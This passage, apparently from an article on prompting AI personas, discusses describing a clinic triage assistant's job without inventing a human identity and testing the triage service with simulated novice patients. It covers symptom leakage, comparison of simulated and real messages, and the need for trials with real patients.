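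The easiest way to avoid the conflict is to describe the job without inventing a person. Anthropic's sample role, a coding assistant that specialises in Python, includes a field but no human career. The clinic's version could be "You are an AI system that sorts patients' messages by urgency for the clinic's nurses." That prompt still needs an audit, but the model can now answer the patient truthfully without contradicting it.

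### Products tested on simulated novices

Developers also use novice labels to test a product before real users see it. The clinic might have one model play patients with no medical knowledge while another runs the triage service. If the simulated patients know too much, the service will look safer than it is.

A real patient having a stroke might notice only that a cup keeps slipping from one hand, and write "I'm clumsy today". A simulated patient whose prompt contains the word "stroke" may mention weakness on one side and slurred speech in the first message, so the triage service only has to recognise a textbook description. The simulated pupils who knew too much leaked knowledge in the same way. Confirming in a questionnaire that the model understands its role doesn't help much, since AgentPersonaBench found that survey answers were a poor guide to behaviour in other settings.

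A safer prompt for a simulated patient leaves out the diagnosis and describes only what the person has felt, in everyday words. It can also specify which symptoms the patient mentions only if asked. The developer can then compare the simulated messages with real ones, for example by counting the symptoms in each patient's first message. If real patients mention one symptom and simulated patients mention four, the simulation is too easy.

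Even a good simulation is better at revealing problems with a service than at showing that it works. If the service confuses a simulated patient who knows more than a real beginner would, it will probably confuse real beginners too, although someone should check that the simulated patient's mistake was one a person would make. Real beginners may still get stuck even if every simulated patient succeeds, so before the clinic relies on that result, it needs to run a trial with real beginners in which a nurse reads every message.
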